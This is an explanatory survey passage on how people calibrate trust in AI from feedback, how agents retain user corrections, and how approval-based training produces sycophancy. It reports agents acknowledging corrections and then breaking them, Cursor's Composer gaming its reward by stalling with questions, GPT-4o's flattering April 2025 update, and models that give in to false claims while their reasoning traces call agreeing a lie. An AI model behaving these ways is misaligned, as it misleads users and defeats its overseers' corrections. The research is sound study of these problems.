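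In this model, a person adjusts both numbers after each trial by an amount that depends on the gap between what they expected and what happened. If they don't find out what happened, they have no gap to learn from. Li and Steyvers did not test delayed or missing feedback. They also made learning easier than it may be with a real chatbot, because someone who read the scores perfectly could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. Their results show that people can quickly learn to interpret a biased AI when feedback is immediate and the scores are informative.

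### When feedback changes nothing

Even people who get feedback don't always use it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on ten trials each of grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every trial, they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future.

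The researchers compared these estimates with a Bayesian benchmark that uses the same Beta distribution as Guo and Yang's model. Suppose someone starts by believing that the AI is 70% accurate and gives that belief as much weight as ten observed results. One failure should lower the estimate to 7 ÷ 11, or about 64%. On average, participants' estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark. In this example, that would be a drop to about 67%.

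That average combines two very different kinds of response. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same 7,200 trials and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change at all after feedback. The estimates that did change moved about 95% as far as the benchmark. The average therefore doesn't mean that everyone gave each result half its proper weight.

An unchanged estimate might mean that a person has stopped learning and is answering out of habit. It could also come from rounding, since someone who answers only in multiples of ten can't report a fall from 70% to 67%. Biswas and colleagues stress that their data cannot separate these explanations. They also warn against reading the 95% as evidence of nearly perfect learning, because it leaves out every case where the estimate didn't change.

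The participants who never changed their estimate during a task's 30 trials provide some evidence of real inertia. Their feedback was about as surprising as everyone else's, but their average error stayed at 29.5 percentage points, while the others' fell from 30.5 to 21.1. Rounding alone would not easily explain why their error stayed so large. But inertia was not a fixed trait, because many people who never revised their estimate in one task revised it in another. Estimates were also more likely to change after a surprising result.

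Occasional large changes in trust ratings could be mistaken for all-or-nothing trust. If a user's rating stays at 80 through several errors and then drops to 50, an observer might think the last error caused the whole drop, when the user had not revised the rating for some time. Unchanged ratings may also help explain why Holland and Neyedli found no reliable change in average trust as their aid improved or got worse.

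When an AI catches a person's mistake, users may trust the person less without trusting the AI more. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a university timetable with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and either an AI assistant caught the mistake or the adviser found it in a rule book. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable. Participants trusted the adviser less after an error, but they didn't trust the AI more when it caught an error than when there was no error to catch.

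Participants could not check the timetable, so they had little evidence that the AI's correction was right. Kim and colleagues note that the AI never made a mistake, which may have limited how much trust in it could vary, and each person had only one interaction. With 109 people in the versions that included an AI, the experiment could also have missed a small gain. Still, if a program catches a mistake in the bookkeeper's accounts, the owner might conclude that the bookkeeper is careless without learning much about the program.

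### Which everyday tasks supply feedback

Feedback helps people judge an AI system if it comes soon, clearly shows success or failure, and reflects the system's own work. Jones and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory it often comes late, depends on many other factors, or never comes. The table applies these conditions to some ordinary requests.

| Request | What the user finds out | Value for judging the AI |
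| --- | --- | --- |
| A shop's opening hours | Whether the door is open that day | High |
| A spreadsheet formula | Whether it runs, and whether the total looks right | Fairly high, though a formula that runs can still be wrong |
| Paying suppliers | A complaint, perhaps weeks later | Fair, if she can trace the payment to the program |
| A job application | Whether an interview follows | Low, because so much else affects the result |
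| A summary of a long report | Nothing, unless she reads the report | None without a check |
| Advice on a family quarrel | No settled answer | None |

In the middle rows, users get some feedback, but mostly about errors they happen to notice. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right, and its user notices a quarter of the mistakes. She sees five errors and concludes that it is 95% accurate. If she changes to an assistant that gets only 60 right, she notices ten errors and puts its accuracy at 90%. Her estimates differ by only five points, though the real difference is 20, because she counts every mistake she misses as a success.

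Checking a random sample of answers avoids this bias. If an assistant is 80% accurate and the user carefully checks 20 of its answers, the chance that she finds no errors is 0.8^20, or about 1%. A sample of this size therefore gives her a good idea of whether the assistant is much worse than it seems. But this only works if someone knows how to check the answers, and nobody can do that for the quarrel.

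Users may also apply what they learn about an AI on tasks they can check to tasks they can't. Biswas and colleagues found that when users' belief about the AI was ten points higher at the end of one task, it tended to be three to four points higher at the start of the next. They treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational response. That seems too strict, because skill at one kind of language work is some evidence of skill at another. Carrying confidence over becomes a problem if nothing in the second task leads users to correct it. A user who has seen a chatbot fix a hundred sentences might trust its legal advice a little more as a result, and find no reason to revise that view.

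### A study that could settle the dispute

None of these experiments followed people through months of using an AI system for their own purposes. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed users in three waves and suggests that they may have drifted towards relying too much on AI for complex technical tasks. Such surveys need support from records of what people do. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants said they checked a language model's output completely, yet accepted its summaries uncritically.

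A better test would follow, for perhaps six months, several thousand people who already use a chatbot at work. Researchers would randomly assign each person one of two commercially available assistants that differ in accuracy on that person's kind of work. Experts would grade a random sample of the answers, and half the users of each assistant would receive the grades every week. With consent, software would record whether users accepted, edited or checked each answer. Researchers would ask about trust only a few times, since frequent questions can prompt people to revise their views.

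The important comparison would be among users who never see the grades and get no other feedback on their tasks. The researchers would also need to measure each user's prior knowledge of the subject. If the knowledgeable users came to rely less on the weaker assistant while the others relied on both equally, that would support the idea that people can use their own judgement as a check, and would show that this check depends on knowing the subject. If even the knowledgeable users relied on both assistants equally, and only those who saw the grades relied less on the weaker one, the results of Jones and colleagues would apply well beyond the laboratory. Employers and developers would then have a strong reason to show users the grades.

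## How AI systems learn from the feedback people give them

Suppose the owner of the bookkeeper's firm asks an AI agent to tidy the accounts folder, and it deletes a spreadsheet she was keeping for the auditor. She types, "You deleted a file I needed. Ask first." A new bookkeeper would probably remember that for years, but whether the agent behaves differently next week depends on what happens to her message.

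Bailey's point about static training applies only to the weights, which are one of the three places where the message could go. Some developers do use corrections to change the weights.

| Where the correction goes | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The current context | Until the conversation ends | This user, in this conversation | The agent loses track of it during a long job |
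| A stored memory | Until someone edits or deletes the note | Usually one user, project or organisation | The agent doesn't retrieve the note, ignores it, or applies it in the wrong case |
| The weights | Until later training overwrites it | Everyone who uses those weights | Training dilutes it, spreads it too widely, or teaches the wrong lesson |

### Corrections in the context and in memory

Within the same conversation, the owner's complaint is already in the model's context, and models are often good at using such remarks. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a model that its code has failed. The model can then often find the faulty part and suggest a repair.

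The correction is lost when she starts a new conversation, unless the agent has saved it. In *How Claude remembers your project*, the AI company Anthropic describes how its coding agent, Claude Code, saves such information. Users can write standing instructions in a file, and Claude writes its own notes based on their corrections and preferences. According to the guide, each session starts without the earlier conversation but loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's notes, which belong to one working copy of a project. If the owner's agent worked this way, the note "ask before deleting files" would still apply to the accounts folder on Monday, but not to a different project.

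Anthropic also warns that Claude treats the instructions and notes as context, not as enforced settings. To block an action regardless of what Claude decides, a user has to set up a hook, a command that runs before Claude uses a tool.

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how well such reminders work. They collected 142 cases of an agent acting against a user's correction in long coding sessions. They turned some of these into 19 new tasks with 29 preferences to check, such as rules about cleaning up files, and varied what information six models had about the preferences.

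| What the agent had besides the task | Preferences it followed |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| All the rules in plain language | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules in plain language | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, plus a checker that tests the agent's work against them | 70.1% |

Poor retrieval explains only part of the problem, because agents that had the right rules in their context still broke nearly half of them. Some acknowledged the correction, or repeated it in their plan, and then failed to follow it. Others treated it as less important than finishing the job. An agent can accept a rule and then break it simply because a rule near the start of a long context has little effect on a step near the end, whereas a bookkeeper who agreed to ask first and then deleted another file would seem careless or defiant.

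The checker is part of Zhou and colleagues' own system, TellOnce, which turns a correction into a rule with a stated scope and can reject an action that breaks it. In a larger test with simulated users, agents learned from corrections and then did new tasks without further corrections. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke 100% of applicable preferences without memory, 93% with Mem0 and 39% with TellOnce. It did the tasks about equally well in all three cases. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, still broke 69% with TellOnce.

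Writing the note correctly is difficult too. The owner's "ask first" leaves unclear whether the agent must ask before deleting temporary files it created, or before renaming something. *Decision Context* (2026) notes that users often correct the same behaviour several times, so only the latest version counts, and that they attach conditions such as "for enterprise clients". Different people in an organisation may also correct the same behaviour in opposite directions. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a memory that recorded the assistant's own suggestion as the user's preference, though she had never accepted it. When she asked for another audiobook, all four agents tested followed the recorded preference.

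A wrong note in an agent's memory can do harm for a long time. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), researchers picked tasks for which an agent's memory returned a lesson they knew to be wrong. Removing the lesson cut the error from 50% of runs to 30% and raised the success rate from 40% to 55%. But deletion may not be enough, because *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) explains that a faulty rule can shape the agent's later work, and the agent may then store new notes based on that work, which remain after someone deletes the original. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a study of sycophancy in agents with memory, correcting the stored notes reduced later errors more than taking a claim back in conversation.

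Even so, stored lessons can last. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested agents on 185 tasks they had previously got wrong. When a stored lesson fixed a mistake once, the fix still worked 77% of the time at the second encounter and 67% at the third, compared with 52% and 43% for agents that just tried again. But many mistakes were never reliably fixed. Agents with stored lessons solved 19% of the tasks at all three encounters, and those without solved 10%.

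### Training a model on what users say next

Kleine Buening and colleagues wanted to turn corrections into lasting changes in the weights without asking anyone to rate answers. Their method uses the fact that a model often behaves better once it has read the user's complaint. It trains the model to behave that way before the complaint arrives:

1. The model answers a request, and the user replies.
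2. The researchers give the same model the request again, this time with the user's reply added as a "future user message".
3. The model doesn't write a new answer. It calculates how likely each word of its original answer would have been if it had known what the user was going to say.
4. The researchers compare these probabilities with the original ones.
5. They adjust the weights so that words which became less likely in hindsight are less likely next time, and words which became more likely are more likely.

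The comparison for each word (strictly each token, which may be part of a word) is

advantage = log(probability knowing the user's reply ÷ probability without it)

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers yes but adds a few words of explanation, and the user complains. The extra words are less likely when the model is also given the complaint, so training discourages them.

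Suppose the owner's agent gave "delete" a 60% probability at the crucial step, but would have given it 6% if her complaint had been in its input. The advantage of "delete" is log(0.06 ÷ 0.60) = −2.3, so training makes deletion less likely at that step. If the complaint would have raised the probability of "ask" from 5% to 50%, the advantage of "ask" is +2.3, and each time the model tries asking, training makes it more likely.

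Kleine Buening and colleagues call this self-distillation. Distillation usually means training one model to imitate another, but here the model imitates itself with more information. On average, the updates in step 5 are the same as those from reducing

loss = sum over words of KL(model without the reply ‖ model with the reply)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the user's reply has nothing to do with the answer, the two sets hardly differ and the model learns almost nothing. When a user who had asked for an email draft followed it with "What is 27*4?", for example, the advantages were close to zero throughout.

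The researchers trained four small open models on 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 user replies. The conversations came from WildFeedback, a collection already filtered for signs of dissatisfaction, correction or revision. The researchers also trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on the same number of unfiltered conversations.

| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before training | After filtered conversations | After unfiltered conversations |
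| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Most of these gains are small. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on general answers, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at maths and coding. A control experiment suggests that the improvement came from the users' reactions. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the answers in the conversations, many of them written by older models, its score for general answers fell to 18.9.

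These benchmarks measure general quality, so they can't show whether any one complaint had a lasting effect. A second experiment, which comes closer to testing this, trained Qwen3-4B on a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. This user preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. In another run, the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. A separate model learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones. But language models played the users and judged the results. A preference for short summaries also applies to every summary, whereas an agent that tidies folders may handle a file like the owner's spreadsheet only a few times a year.

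### Deciding which cases a lesson fits

A model trained on "ask first" might start asking before every trivial step. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to prevent this by splitting each user message into parts and sorting the parts by how they relate to the original task:

- Fix: something every fully correct answer must have, such as a corrected fact.
- Spec: one good option among several, such as explaining an idea with a kitchen analogy.
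- Null: anything that offers no reliable lesson about the task, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

By this test, the owner's message probably contains two kinds of lesson. Keeping the files she needs is part of any competent tidying, so it would be a Fix. Asking first might only be a Spec, because the agent could instead have moved old files to an archive without asking. She might disagree, but an untrained copy of the model decides how each lesson is classified.

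Li and colleagues then train two adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The Generalist learns the Fix parts as default behaviour. It is trained with a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method that adds a term to keep it close to its original behaviour. The Specialist reads a task and the Generalist's draft and checks whether a Spec applies and is still missing. If so, the Specialist writes a short instruction and the Generalist revises the draft once. Otherwise the draft stays as it is.

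On MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated feedback, the two adapters raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while Kleine Buening and colleagues' older method raised it only to 49.6. The larger Ministral3-14B rose from 49.8 to 53.2 with the two adapters and fell to 48.7 with the older method.

It was crucial to teach the Specialist when to leave a draft alone. The full system, trained on real conversations, followed instructions correctly on 69.7% of a standard test. Without examples in which the right choice was to change nothing, it scored 57.6%, about eight points below the model before any of this training. Combining the Fix and Spec lessons in the default behaviour lowered the score less, to 67.6%.

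Real users also gave fully usable feedback much less often than simulated users, on about half of tasks compared with 97%. Li and colleagues judged feedback usable if it was relevant to the answer, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Training on real feedback raised Ministral3-14B's win rate on held-out requests from real users by only about one percentage point. Results from tests with simulated users, which include most tests of memory and personalisation, may therefore be too optimistic.

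### A separate adjustment for each user

The Specialist's input includes the task and the draft but not who is asking, so it can't learn that one owner likes questions and another hates them. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate adjustment for each user and leaves the weights unchanged.

As a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which affects the words that follow. Wang and colleagues record this state during the model's first reply in a conversation and again during a reply after the user has asked for changes. They subtract one from the other and average the result over all of that user's conversations:

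user's direction = average of (state after feedback − state in first reply)

When the user asks something new, they add a small multiple of this direction to the model's state:

adjusted state = state + strength × user's direction

One way for a model to learn a user's preferences is to average the changes in its state across their conversations. This assumes that changes caused by the topic of one conversation will mostly cancel out, while those caused by the user's repeated requests will remain. Someone who repeatedly says "make it shorter" or "show the derivation" would push the state in much the same direction each time. The model doesn't need to reread the old conversations, and no one has to put the preference into words.

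Wang and colleagues tested the method on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Each simulated user had 60 short conversations with a model. Another language model, playing the same user, then compared answers on ten new topics without knowing which were adjusted. The researchers converted the comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The best version rated 1605, and the unadjusted model 1364. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the best version would win about four in five comparisons with the unadjusted model.

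However, another person's direction might have produced much of that gain. For five of the users, Wang and colleagues also tried directions taken from other people. With the same model, the user's own direction beat these by only 32 to 72 points, depending on the settings, though this comparison and the earlier one may not be on exactly the same scale. Perhaps most of the simulated users wanted similar changes.

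A single direction can make answers shorter or more formal in general, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it has limited capacity to represent preferences that depend on the situation. One such preference is "ask before deleting files, except temporary ones". A direction may also stop working when the developer updates the model, and the system would then lose what it had learned about the user's preferences.

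### When learning makes a model worse

Most of these experiments lasted only a few rounds of training. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulations, lasting two weeks to a year, in which small models learned every night from the day's work. In the main set, a model with 0.6 billion weights did 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and a simulated customer reacted to each attempt. Each night, the system trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes, and the judge differed between simulations.

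| What decided which attempts to learn from | Average score after 14 days (about 13 at the start) |
| --- | --- |
| The true result | 63 |
| The customer's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 27 |
| The model's own judgement, after hearing the customer | 23 |
| No learning | 14 |

Models that judged their own work learned quickly and then got worse. Those that judged themselves after hearing from the customer peaked at about 52 in the first week of a year-long run and ended the year at 5, below where they started. A model that learned from the true results stayed at about 60. The self-judging models had also trained on second attempts, which may explain part of the gap.

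Kongsilp then used a second model, which never changed, to read the customers' reactions. This worked fairly well when customers said plainly what they thought. When they behaved more like people, some gave up politely. One shopper whose assistant had bought nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the second model gave that reaction full marks. In three of five simulations, the training on the first night included reactions like this, and scores fell to 3 or below and never recovered.

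An improved reader first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five simulations scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. Clear verdicts were rare, so these models learned from only about two attempts a day. By day 60, their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp doesn't know why they fell, since few of the lessons were wrong.

In a second set of simulations, the models worked in customer service, where customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking. They thanked it sincerely either way, and even a perfect reader of their reactions could only have learned what they knew. Of the conversations that the reader accepted, 80% were failures. The larger of the two models, with 1.7 billion weights, went from completing 23% of its test tasks to completing 4%. People often can't tell whether a chatbot's answer is right, and a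 system that learns from their thanks will pick up their mistakes along with their preferences.

Learning from the true results didn't fully protect this model either. Its score fell from 23% to 13%, apparently because most of the successes it learned from came from airline bookings. It got better at those and worse at the other work. With only three simulations of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

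These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may judge their own work better. The shopping task was also unusually simple. Almost all that the models learned, or lost, was the habit of completing a purchase instead of browsing until they ran out of steps, and a subtler skill might not be lost so suddenly. Still, the results are a warning about learning from early reactions. In seven of the 20 shopping simulations with a separate reader, the model learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below.

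### A product that trains on its users

Some companies already update a model's weights based on how users respond to it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains a model called Tab on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions for their next edit. Cursor says this is unusual because most other developers train on fixed data or labels from paid workers, and release a new model only every few months. It reported that a new version of Tab trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

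*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar process for Cursor's coding agent, Composer. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the agent, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, then tests and releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, reported without a margin of error.

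Complaints about Composer would change its later behaviour, at least if enough users complain, whereas Al points out that blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn doesn't change its later routes. But the feedback is averaged over many users, so one programmer can't tell whether her own complaint made any difference. The developer also has to choose which behaviour counts as satisfaction, and the model may find an easier way to earn the reward than by satisfying users.

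One of Composer's mistakes closely resembles the owner's complaint. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. To a user, it could have looked as if the model had learned to be careful. Cursor changed the reward because the model would otherwise have edited less and less. If the owner's agent starts asking before it deletes files, she can't be sure from that alone that it has learned the lesson she intended.

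### One model, many users

When the owner corrects her bookkeeper, only that bookkeeper learns. The bookkeeper may keep up the habit of asking questions at her next job, and if her new employer finds them annoying, she can stop asking there without forgetting what the first employer wanted.

An AI system can separate these things much more sharply. If the agent saves the correction in the owner's notes, the correction won't affect anyone else's folder, and another firm may lose the same kind of file the next day. If the developer trains the correction into shared weights, people who never complained might be spared the same loss. But the new habit would also affect people who like their folders tidied without questions, and the owner's message might have no noticeable effect among thousands of others.

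A change to the weights can also be limited to one person if she has her own copy or adapter, as in Kongsilp's simulations and the experiment with the summaries. She can then teach it habits that would irritate other users. But all the feedback has to come from her, and she may not provide enough if she rarely gives a clear verdict. Her mistakes and polite thanks would also affect the model more than if the feedback came from millions of users.

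There is good evidence that AI systems can learn specific corrections within a conversation, but the evidence is mixed on whether that learning lasts afterwards. Agents can keep a lesson and use it on new tasks, though they often fail to follow it. Training on complaints can also improve a model's general behaviour. In some tests, mostly with simulated users, systems have limited a lesson to the cases where it applies. They are much less reliable at learning from what people leave unsaid, such as when a shopper says thanks and leaves without buying anything. A human assistant would usually know that he hadn't got what he wanted.

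Losing someone's confidence can also lead a person to change behavior that nobody has corrected. A bookkeeper who has lost the owner's trust might start double-checking work that nobody has complained about. None of these experiments tested whether an AI system would respond in a similar way, because they treated feedback as information about the task or the user's preferences.

Researchers could test this by giving several copies of an agent the same correction about deleted files. Some copies would also read that the owner no longer trusts the agent with her accounts. Others would read an equally stern remark about something else, since any stern text might make a model more cautious. Every copy would then do an unrelated job, such as paying a supplier whose bank details have just changed. If the copies told they had lost her trust checked the new details most often, that would be evidence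 that the agent responds to lost trust as well as to instructions.

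## Whether learning from approval makes an AI system trustworthy

When the owner of the bookkeeper's firm complains that an agent deleted the wrong file, the agent gets information about her work. Her thumbs-up on an answer may show only that she liked it. Developers can train on both kinds of feedback, and people disagree about what a system learns from large numbers of thumbs-up ratings.

Some argue that feedback teaches a system what people need, because users know things the developer can't, such as whether the code ran or the letter suited its reader. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls user ratings often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Others argue that a system learns from feedback what people like, and so could win more trust without becoming more accurate or honest. Researchers call this failing sycophancy, a model's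 tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

The two sides disagree about answers that please users but that users can't check. They have little to argue about when users can check an answer. If a formula doesn't run, for example, the user dislikes it because it is bad.

### A pleasing answer about tax

Suppose the owner took her family along to a trade fair and asks a chatbot whether the firm can deduct the whole cost of the trip from its taxes. The firm can deduct only her own share, but she would be more pleased to hear that it can deduct everything.

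Suppose many users ask similar questions and rate the answers honestly. Half of those who get the accurate answer approve of it, and 80% of those who get a pleasing but wrong answer approve of that. The model starts by giving each answer half the time. In a toy version of training, each round multiplies the chance of an answer by 1 plus its approval rate, then rescales the two chances to add up to 100%. The odds of the pleasing answer over the accurate one therefore grow by a factor of 1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2 per round. After ten rounds they are 1.2^10, or about 6 to 1, and the model gives the wrong answer 86% of the time.

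Now suppose the developer waits a year before asking for ratings. By then, some users have learned from the tax office that the pleasing answer was wrong, and they no longer approve of it. If a quarter of those who originally approved have found out, its approval falls to 60%, still above the accurate answer's 50%. Training favours the accurate answer only if more than 37.5% of them have found out.

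Alternatively, an accountant could check a random sample of the answers. For each sampled answer, the developer replaces the user's rating with full approval if the answer is right and no approval if it is wrong.

| Feedback used in training | Approval of the accurate answer | Approval of the pleasing answer | How often the model gives the wrong answer after ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
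| Immediate ratings | 50% | 80% | 86% |
| Ratings after a year, a quarter have found out | 50% | 60% | 66% |
| Ratings after a year, three quarters have found out | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Immediate ratings, with 30% of answers checked | 65% | 56% | 36% |

The accountant has to check only about 23% of the answers for the accurate answer to score higher than the pleasing one, because each check can raise the accurate answer's score as well as lower the pleasing one's. But checking works only for questions an expert can settle, and waiting works only if users eventually learn the truth. Until they do, they would probably put more trust in the model that gave them the pleasing answer.

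### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the weight of each affects what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

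Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, partly from user feedback. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. User feedback therefore helped expose the problem as well as cause it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. Each click rates only one answer, and a user who enjoys one flattering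 reply may grow uneasy after twenty.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effects of the different changes. The case is therefore stronger evidence that approval can get a bad version through testing than that the clicks alone made the version bad.

OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and let problems with behaviour block a launch even when users seemed happy. Long-term satisfaction works like the ratings collected after a year and has the same limit.

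### How much people prefer agreement

If people nearly always preferred to hear that they were right, any system trained on their ratings would tend towards sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) looks for this preference in three public collections of human judgements. In each, people had compared answers from language models and picked the one they preferred. The researchers had another language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

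| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (people using a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The preference for agreement was weak overall, and some of it was reasonable. In all three collections, people preferred agreement when they had made a valid factual claim, which supports the view that approval carries information about quality. But when they had made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, the preference for agreement was −2.3 points in Community Alignment and +23.4 in Chatbot Arena.

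Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the rater's role may matter. Someone voting on Chatbot Arena may pick the answer they like, whereas a rater in a study of values may think harder about which is better. Customers clicking a thumbs-up are probably more like the Chatbot Arena voters. If so, their approval would be least reliable when they ask about their own quarrels.

A weak preference can still do damage if training acts on it for long enough. In the toy example, with approval rates of 52% and 50%, the model would give the pleasing answer 79% of the time after 100 rounds. Real training includes other signals that may counteract this, as OpenAI's main signal apparently did before the April update.

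Developers also use language models as raters, and the instructions for those models can introduce the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour agreement. They trained a small model using judges instructed to emphasise or play down one of these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with judges that emphasised the value than with judges that played it down. Among values picked at random, emphasis raised inappropriate agreement for some and lowered it for others.

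Information about the user had the largest effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. The memory that lets an agent keep the owner's corrections could therefore also make it more likely to agree with her when she is wrong.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

A system that learns from complaints needs to recognise when a complaint is mistaken. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a language model play a user who is sure of something false and never gives in, making a new argument each turn for up to 25 turns. The test used 100 questions that had a false premise and 100 requests for advice that assumed a stereotype. The model being tested counted as giving in when it stated the false claim as true in its own voice.

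| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek's model correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on turn 12. Its reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its reply, contained a statement that agreeing would be a lie and a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Tang and colleagues analysed traces from turns where models gave in, for the models whose traces they could read. The correct position still appeared in 50% to 89% of those traces, so in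 those cases, at least, the model gave in for some reason other than lacking the right answer.

The percentages for false facts include a few questions (between two and eight per model) that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the answers, including its own, though a human rater agreed with 88% of its verdicts in a sample of 100. Few users argue about a topic such as traffic lights for 25 turns, so the figures measure how models behave under sustained pressure rather than how often people encounter sycophancy in practice.

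A less hostile test gave milder results. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports an audit in which Anthropic looked for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or apology. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77, across about 4,000 automated investigations of each model. These are the developer's own scores, and a model that rarely flatters anyone unprompted could still give in when pushed. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared chat interfaces with the connections that programmers use and found that sycophancy differs between them, so a test of one may not describe the other.

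Most other remedies are still proposals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters, and balancing the data so that training doesn't reward agreement most in the cases that call for correction. They also cite Ibrahim and others, who found that training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic, so developers may have to give up some friendliness. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. When Tang and colleagues tested two small models from one family, the version trained to reason at length gave in to stereotypes more often than the ordinary version (62% against 44%).

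### What models expect people to repay

A system can learn from approval that someone liked its work, but not that they are relying on it. In the trust game, a receiver who was trustworthy in Karen Jones's sense would repay the sender because the sender had relied on her.

Yan and colleagues used the game to study 20 language models, but mostly asked them to predict a receiver's behaviour rather than to play. Each model read how five earlier pairs of players had behaved and estimated what share of the money the next receiver would return. The researchers used that estimate to generate five new pairs, showed them to the model, and repeated the process 30 times. Because the model saw only five pairs at a time, the starting examples gradually lost their influence, and its estimates came to reflect its own expectations.

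GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the human average of 37.2%, while those of GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast were lower. The expectations of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B clustered around two separate levels, which could correspond to two kinds of player.

In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 took the receiver's role and chose what to return after seeing one earlier exchange. Predictions based on its own expectations correlated with its choices at 0.82, but predictions that assumed no prior expectations reached 0.79, so GPT-4.1 may have been largely following the example it had just read.

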